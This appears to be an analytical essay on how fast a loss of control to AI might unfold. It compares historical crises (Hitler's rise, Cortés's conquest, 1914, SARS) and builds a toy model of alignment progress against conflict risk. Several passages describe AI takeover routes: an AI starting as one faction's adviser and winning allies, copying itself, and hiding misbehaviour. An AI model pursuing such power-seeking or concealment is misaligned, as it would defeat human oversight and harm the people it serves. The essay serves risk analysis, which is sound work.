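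Germany's conservatives had plenty of warning about Adolf Hitler, who had led a failed coup in 1923 and openly despised parliament. They still helped make him chancellor on 30 January 1933 because they wanted his voters' support. The Nazis held only three cabinet seats, including Hitler's. Franz von Papen, the conservative vice-chancellor, reportedly boasted that within two months he and his allies would have Hitler squeaking in a corner.

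Hitler no longer needed parliament to make laws 52 days after he became chancellor in 1933. After a fire at the parliament building on 27 February, an emergency decree suspended civil liberties. On 23 March parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the government make laws without it. Only the Social Democrats voted against the act, since the Communist members were in prison or in hiding. By mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party.

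President Paul von Hindenburg and the army could still have removed Hitler. On 30 June 1934, Hitler began having rivals inside his own movement murdered, along with several conservative critics. The generals mostly approved, because the army had feared the Nazi stormtroopers. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over the presidency's powers and soldiers swore loyalty to him personally. The point of no return could reasonably be placed anywhere in the 16 months between the Enabling Act and Hindenburg's death. For much of that time Hitler could still have been removed legally, but the people entitled to do it were dead, too frightened to act, or content to keep him in power.

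Some native leaders in Mexico misjudged Cortés in a similar way, though their mistake was much more understandable because they knew almost nothing about Spain. In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo uses the conquest as a precedent for an AI takeover. Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, against an Aztec Empire of several million people. By the final assault on its capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. According to Learn's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the city fell on 13 August.

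Kokotajlo argued that an AI would not need godlike technology, or more power than everyone else combined, to take over the world. He cited Cortés, who had better weapons and more experience of first encounters with foreign peoples, but was not invincible, knew little about Mexico and was defying his own superiors. Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a mostly diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. An AI might similarly begin as an adviser to one human faction and end up as its real ruler.

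### What allies and smallpox explain

Historians object that the story of 500 Spaniards conquering the Aztec empire is a myth. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo argues that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala, who had held out against the empire for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards in September 1519, then joined them and supplied food, shelter and tens of thousands of experienced warriors.

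Carballo also explains why the alliance looked sensible to the Tlaxcalans. A victorious city-state in central Mexico usually taxed its neighbours and left them to run their own politics and religion, so the Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect Spain to impose direct rule. They did keep some autonomy for the rest of the sixteenth century.

At least 98% of the army at Tenochtitlan was native, and without those allies Cortés would almost certainly have lost. This is a problem for the view that 500 men defeated millions. It is much less of a problem for Kokotajlo, whose argument depends on a small group winning allies, but it does mean that the allies' choices were decisive.

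Disease is the more serious objection. Smallpox reached the mainland in April or May 1520 with a Spanish force that had come to arrest Cortés. On 30 June the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and nearly destroyed his army. Smallpox reached the city in September or October. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had won that victory, 80 days into his reign.

*Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) compares accounts of Mexico's 1520 smallpox epidemic in Spanish and in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. McCaa rejects historian Francis Brooks's claim that the epidemic was as mild as smallpox in Europe, but he also thinks the old estimate that half the population died is too high. The sources don't allow a precise count, though one Spanish soldier testified that more than a quarter of the native people died and that this shortened the war. The sudden death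 of the Aztec ruler Cuitlahuac also left his young successor no time to secure the loyalty of subject towns, and Cortés won them over one by one.

Kokotajlo replies that smallpox struck Cortés's allies too, and that Cortés had already entered the capital and taken its emperor hostage before the disease arrived. Both points are correct, so smallpox explains little about the first year of the conquest, but it helps explain why the Aztecs couldn't follow up their victory in June 1520. The case best supports Kokotajlo's own narrower suggestion in the comments that a moderate advantage can be enough for a tiny group to dominate a large region already in chaos.

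By 1513, without the help of an epidemic, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes against enemies with more cannons than he had. But he wanted only the ports and didn't try to conquer whole empires.

### Two crises that people contained

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, home to more than two million people. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted to send an armed convoy. Others doubted that the Western powers could stay in the city. President Harry Truman chose to supply Berlin by air, although few people expected aircraft to carry enough coal for the winter.

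The Western powers kept Berlin supplied with more than 270,000 flights, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949. The airlift left the next move to Stalin, who would have had to shoot down unarmed transport planes to stop it. It also gave diplomats almost eleven months to negotiate without committing anyone to war. The flights used three air corridors that the occupying powers had agreed to in writing in 1945, but the West had no comparable agreement for the roads. Truman was luckier than Wilhelm, because the option he needed already existed. He was also the only leader with nuclear weapons, which probably made Stalin more careful.

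SARS, which is caused by a close relative of the COVID-19 virus, is a fairer comparison for the pandemic than Berlin. It emerged in southern China in November 2002 and spread to more than two dozen countries, but health authorities had contained it by July 2003, after about 8,000 cases. Governments were not much wiser then than in 2020, but SARS was easier to contain because people mostly infected others after becoming visibly ill, so hospitals knew whom to isolate.

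Pellis and colleagues explain that if each patient would infect four others, but only after falling ill, isolating the sick could be enough to stop an outbreak. If each would infect only two, but mostly before feeling ill, governments may have to restrict healthy people as well. A virus that spreads more slowly can therefore be harder to control. Likewise, a weaker AI that hides what it is doing could be more dangerous than a stronger one that misbehaves openly.

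### What recurs, and what doesn't

Nearly all the failures involved mixed signals. Grey's silence, the rescue of one bank and not another, and official reassurance about a new virus all let people believe what suited them. Partners who expected to control a newcomer were decisive in Germany and Mexico, but played no part in the pandemic or the financial crisis. Rigid plans mattered most in 1914, whereas in 2008 the authorities arguably had too few plans, since they improvised one rescue after another.

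More time did not reliably produce a better result. The Aztecs had more than two years, and Hitler's opponents had 18 months. Both soon lost the ability to act together, and the remaining months helped the other side more. If this carries over to AI, a forecast that people will have a year to respond is less reassuring than it sounds. Much would depend on whether, at the end of that year, they still had a response that everyone could carry out.

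The crises also differ in whether anyone wanted the bad outcome. Nobody planned the pandemic or the crash, while Hitler and Cortés pursued their goals and lied about them. An accidental loss of control would look more like the pandemic or the crash, and a misaligned AI seeking power would look more like the cases of Hitler and Cortés.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

No human adversary has been able to copy itself or speed up its own thinking. Cortés had to persuade each new ally, and Hitler had to find loyal people to run every ministry. An AI with enough chips could run a thousand more copies of itself within hours, all with the same aims. A virus copies itself, but it can't plan, and spreading doesn't shorten its doubling time.

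In the lockdown example, cases doubled every three days and grew about 200-fold in 23 days. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, cases would have grown about 14,000-fold over the same period. People who learned from COVID-19 to act early on exponential growth could still act far too late when the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Some differences from the Spanish conquest of Mexico favour people. Developers can test a new model thousands of times and retrain it before release, while the emperor Moctezuma had no way to rehearse his meeting with Cortés. AI also still depends on chips and power stations that people operate, whereas the Aztecs had no supply they could cut off to disable the Spaniards' swords.

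### Choosing cases without choosing the answer

Anyone who selects crises by how they ended can support almost any conclusion. Kokotajlo wanted to show that small forces can win and picked three that did. When someone asked him about failed conquistadors, he thought that perhaps six to twelve expeditions had wandered the Americas and found little, and that many of their members had starved. He didn't know how many had failed elsewhere. Chin's examples, the Chilean coup and the flash crash, also illustrate his categories but don't show how common either is.

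A better method is to choose a type of crisis first and then count every case. Mombauer points out that the great powers normally settled their disputes by conferences and mediation before 1914. They avoided fighting one another over Morocco in 1905–1906 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908–1909 and the Balkan Wars of 1912–1913. Including the crisis of 1914, one of five major crises led to a general war. The powers had much the same alliances and fears throughout, so the alliances alone can't explain why the 1914 crisis ended differently.

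If every crisis has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, five crises have about a 67% chance of producing at least one, so a failure rate of one in five is more dangerous than it may sound for a single crisis. This calculation assumes that the crises are independent, but those before the First World War were not. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, still regretted that his country had not fought Serbia in 1909, and he demanded war the day after Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination in 1914.

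## Whether this is the most dangerous speed

The Aztecs had more than two years to respond to Cortés, while Europe's governments had 37 days in the crisis of 1914, yet the Aztecs fared no better. If AI is similar, losing control over months or a few years could be more dangerous than losing it faster or more slowly. Rivals would have time to race, steal from one another and fight, but governments wouldn't have time to learn how to stop them. Many people who write about AI risk disagree and think that slower is safer, and a few see some advantages in speed.

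### The case for going slowly

In an early essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff would help safety research in two ways. Researchers don't know what form human-level AI will take, so some of their current work may be useless. In a slow takeoff they could study systems similar to human-level AI, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, as it has with climate change, and that might lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much work on the problem.

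They value slowness so much that they would perhaps prefer AI modelled on the brain. Such AI would be harder to understand and control, but its opacity might also stop it from improving itself quickly.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord nevertheless advise safety researchers to prepare mainly for a fast takeoff. Suppose 100 people would work on safety in a fast takeoff and 10,000 in a slow one. One more researcher adds 1% to the effort in the first case and 0.01% in the second. Even if a fast takeoff has only a one in ten chance, preparing for it adds about eleven times as much on average as preparing for a slow one. A reader asked whether this depends on how hard alignment is, since 1% more effort may achieve nothing if a fast takeoff is almost hopeless. The worry seems fair, but the reply was that it calls for only a modest adjustment because nobody has a robust estimate of the difficulty.

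The essay counts months as fast and years or decades as slow, with no category in between, so a loss of control over eight months would be fast and one over three years slow. Three years would give researchers time to study nearly finished systems, which is the essay's first benefit of a slow takeoff. It would help much less with the second, building a movement, since the movement against climate change took decades.

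Amodei makes the narrower claim that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies use the time to advance alignment. Christiano argued earlier that gradual progress would make the danger obvious while people could still prepare. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for OpenAI's strategy without judging it, and adds that a fast takeoff leaves no time to coordinate once the danger is clear and close.

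*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover if the world secures about ten years for safety work, and 75% if hardly anyone tries to prevent it. The gap probably overstates what ten years alone would achieve, because a world that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would also take the danger much more seriously in other ways.

People might also use the time badly. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* predicts that attitudes will change as AI becomes obviously more capable than people, but leaves open whether people will become more wary or more trusting. Its author looks for a trap when a stronger chess player seems to blunder, but never checks a calculator's sums by hand. If officials come to trust AI the way people trust calculators, a longer takeoff would mostly give them more time to hand over decisions.

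*Factorio, Accelerando, Empathizing with Empires and Moderate Takeoffs* is pessimistic even about a takeoff lasting several decades. In the most optimistic scenario its author can imagine without fully aligned AI, people who upload their minds to computers outcompete everyone else, and the world becomes posthuman within a few centuries. This is a reason not to rely on time alone, though most people would still prefer a few centuries to a few months.

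### Long enough for a war, too short for a treaty

According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom concluded in his 2014 book that a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe and a fast one particularly dangerous. He didn't rank a moderate takeoff as the most dangerous, but anyone who does can build on his description of groups scrambling for advantage under existing institutions.

If American and Chinese companies are four months apart when a three-day takeoff begins, the Chinese government may not know about it until it is over. If takeoff instead lasts 18 months, spies can steal the leading model, the follower can catch up, and generals on both sides can plan attacks on data centres. A treaty with inspections would probably take longer than 18 months to negotiate, since Washington and Moscow needed six years to negotiate the missile treaty of 1987. In a 30-year takeoff, the American and Chinese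 governments could negotiate a treaty, discover its loopholes and negotiate another.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff would probably leave several groups with powerful AI, but consider it unclear whether this is good overall. It would keep the balance of power closer to today's, and one AI system's betrayal would be less likely to ruin everything. A reader of their essay replied that a slow takeoff could also lead to arms races and conflict that a quick monopoly would avoid, though more people might have a say in the result. The reader also considered takeoffs of hours, days or months improbable and suggested concentrating on those lasting a few years.

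None of this shows that the middle speed is worse than a sudden takeoff, since governments wouldn't adapt in three days either. The middle speed is worse only if the extra time does harm, by giving people opportunities to fight or cut corners, and that harm outweighs the benefit of what safety researchers learn.

### Fewer rivals and less spare hardware

In a very fast takeoff, the first company to reach superintelligence might have no serious competitor when it got there. Nobody would have time to steal its work, and it would have less reason to skip precautions than a company whose rival is a month behind. This fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that more teams can make a race more dangerous.

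However, a sudden takeoff would avoid a fight over who controls superintelligence mainly because the question would be settled before anyone else could take part. The outcome would then depend on one company and one AI system. If the system were misaligned, no other system would be strong enough to resist it. If it were aligned, the company might hold more power than any government. Forethought argues that many other challenges would remain even if alignment succeeded, because decades of scientific and technological change would be compressed into months or years.

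Another argument for speed is that the supply of chips would keep growing during a delay. Suppose there are enough chips to run 1,000 copies of the first human-level AI when it arrives, and the supply doubles every year. If the same AI arrives five years later, there will be enough for 32,000 copies. The extra chips are known as a hardware overhang. They could shorten a takeoff from years to months, because the AI wouldn't have to wait for new factories.

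This argument supports reaching human-level AI earlier, but it gives no reason to hurry from there to superintelligence. Someone who accepts it could still want that second stage to be as slow as possible.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* doubted that much hardware would be unused, because if chips are cheap and useful, developers should be running weaker systems on them long before AI reaches human level. This is a good objection as long as companies are racing, since they buy chips as fast as they can. Some overhang would remain, though, because a company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run many copies of it.

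The worry is more serious if governments stop AI development but let chip production continue. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that progress could be explosive when the pause ends, and that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI. In an extreme case, the pause would last until someone could run dangerous AI on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it. A government could reduce the problem by limiting chip production as well as training, but it would then have to restrict an industry that also supplies hospitals and banks.

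### A simple model of the trade-off

A small model can show when the middle is worst. It is only an illustration, and its numbers aren't estimates. Let T be the length of the transition to superintelligence in years. The chance of success is the chance that researchers solve alignment, s(T), multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disastrous conflict:

success = s(T) × e^(−min(T, c)/b)

s(T) = p + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−T/a))

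Here *p* is the chance that alignment goes well even if the transition is sudden. Research removes about 63% of the remaining risk in *a* years, so a larger *a* means slower progress. The danger of conflict lasts for up to *c* years, after which governments have adapted, and a smaller *b* makes conflict more likely. In the table, *b* is 5 and *c* is 3, so the chance of a disastrous conflict is 18% in the first year and 45% over three years.

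In a three-year transition with p = 0.5 and a = 10, the chance of solving alignment rises from 50% to 63%, but the chance of avoiding conflict is only 55%. Multiplying the two gives a 35% chance of success, compared with 50% for a sudden transition.

| Length of transition | p = 0.5, a = 10 | p = 0.5, a = 3 | p = 0.1, a = 10 | p = 0.1, a = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
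| 1 year | 45% | 53% | 15% | 29% |
| 3 years | 35% | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 10 years | 45% | 54% | 37% | 53% |
| 30 years | 54% | 55% | 52% | 55% |

In the first column, three years is the worst length, and a slow transition is better than a sudden one only if it lasts more than 17 years. When p is only 0.1, a longer transition is almost always better. (With a = 3, the chance of success dips by about a quarter of a percentage point just before the third year.) If a sudden transition would almost certainly fail, people have little to lose by taking longer, even if the risk of war is high.

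The result also depends more on p than on a. With a = 10, a three-year transition is worse than a sudden one if p is above 24%. If researchers use the time much better, so that a = 3, the threshold rises to 43%. A transition of intermediate speed is therefore the worst only if a sudden one would have a fair chance of going well and people use the extra time too poorly to outweigh the risk of conflict.

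*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly weighs the dangers of waiting against the danger of the transition. It finds that the best time to deploy is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk. The same rule applies here during the years of conflict. At b = 5, waiting another month helps only while the chance of solving alignment is growing by more than about 20% of its current value per year. A company that starts at 10% can easily manage that, since reaching 13% within a year would be enough, but one that starts at 50% would have to reach 60%.

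The recovery after three years depends entirely on the assumption that the danger of conflict ends. If the danger lasted ten years instead, a 30-year transition in the first column would succeed only 13% of the time, and a sudden transition would be by far the safest. The model also treats conflict and alignment as independent. In a real arms race, companies would probably do less safety work, so the table makes medium-length transitions look better than they should.

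### Which assumptions fit the evidence

The evidence from 2026 suggests that p is fairly low. METR's reviewers attributed the low risk from Anthropic's July models mainly to the models' limited abilities. A sudden transition would remove that protection without giving anyone time to replace it. The attack on Hugging Face is another reason for doubt.

If Greenblatt's case with almost no safety effort stands in for a sudden transition, his 75% risk of takeover implies a p of about 25%. That is close to the 24% at which a three-year transition and an instant one are equally dangerous in the model when a = 10. Yudkowsky and Soares would put p close to zero, so they should prefer almost any delay, although they doubt that a slower takeoff by itself would save anyone. Optimists who think alignment is mostly solved should worry more about intermediate speeds than pessimists do.

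How well people would use the time is harder to judge. Amodei's claim about a year or two fits a small value of a, perhaps 2 or 3. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them, which fits a value of 10 or more. Events in 2026 partly support both views. Companies investigated the Hugging Face attack and changed some practices within weeks, but Anthropic's models were meanwhile improving twice as fast as before.

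*Redefining Fast Takeoff* points out that real-world time isn't always what matters, using the example of human-level AI made by simulating people in virtual environments. If trustworthy simulated researchers worked 100 times as fast as people, they could do almost six years of research in three weeks. AI could speed up alignment work in this way if people had good reason to trust it. It would speed up diplomacy much less, because presidents and parliaments would still have to agree. In the model, a would shrink while c stayed the same, and the best transition might then take months.

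The conflict rate in the table is probably too high if it refers only to war. The great powers went through five major crises from 1905 to 1914 and fought one general war, which is roughly half the rate in the model. At that rate and with a = 10, p would have to be above 43% for a three-year transition to be worse than a sudden one. Theft and sabotage are more likely than war, but people could recover from many of them.

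A loss of control over a few years is probably less dangerous than an overnight one, because alignment methods are too unreliable for a sudden transition to have a good chance of going well. The advantage could be small, though. With p at 25% and a at 10, three years of warnings, research and summits would leave the chance of success roughly unchanged. A loss of control over a few years also looks more dangerous than a change over decades under nearly every assumption in the table.

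### Waiting first or going slowly

A delay before the transition has a different effect from a slower transition. If researchers had three more years before takeoff began and worked at the same pace as in the table's first column, p would rise from 50% to 63%, and a sudden transition would succeed 63% of the time. If the transition itself were spread over those three years, it would succeed 35% of the time, because rivals would be within reach of superintelligence the whole time.

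This comparison favours an early delay too much, because early research is probably less useful. Amodei makes this argument about the pause proposed in 2023. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after human-level AI becomes available, when researchers can test the actual system and get help from it. He supposes that this period would last weeks to months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then much slower gains. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards human-level AI and pausing briefly before anyone scales it up or deploys it widely.

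The model supports a short late pause if he is right about the productive period. Suppose p is 0.5, and research is so productive during the first six months that a = 1, then a returns to 10. A six-month pause raises the chance of success from 50% to 63%, even with the usual danger of conflict, but a three-year pause lowers it to 42%. Months could then be the safest length and years the most dangerous, though both are in the middle range.

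Bostrom bases his advice on what is best for people alive now, who face illness and death while they wait for superintelligence to find cures. Under his simplest formula, people should launch superintelligence once the risk of catastrophe falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is today's yearly death rate, which he sets at 1 in 40, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.22 and people should launch when the risk reaches about 10%. If the risk starts at 50%, reaching that level takes a little over seven years.

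The best time to launch comes much sooner if waiting is more dangerous. If the illustrative model's conflict rate of 0.2 a year replaces the ordinary death rate, the formula gives a launch after only about three months, when the risk reaches 47%. This overstates the danger of waiting, because it treats every conflict as fatal to everyone. When Bostrom doubled the death rate, the best pauses became only modestly shorter. But he too expects near-human AI to make the world more dangerous, through new bioweapons or war, and considers this a reason to keep a late pause short.

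Bostrom's formula also gives no weight to people who aren't yet born, and someone who cares about them would wait longer. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected to Bostrom's comparison with a patient who needs risky surgery, because in the paper's analysis a planner decides when to operate and the patient's own wishes don't count. A better formula wouldn't easily answer that objection, since many people might refuse a gamble that would lengthen their lives on average.

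It may already be too late for a pure delay. AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, so by some definitions the takeoff has begun, and a pause now would partly be a slower transition with rivals close behind. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable but wants developers to slow down during the part of the transition he considers most treacherous. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take precautions, because this requires no new bureaucracy and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Current leads of only a few months could cover much of the productive period Bostrom expects, but a company would have to recognise when that period had started and stop while it was still ahead.
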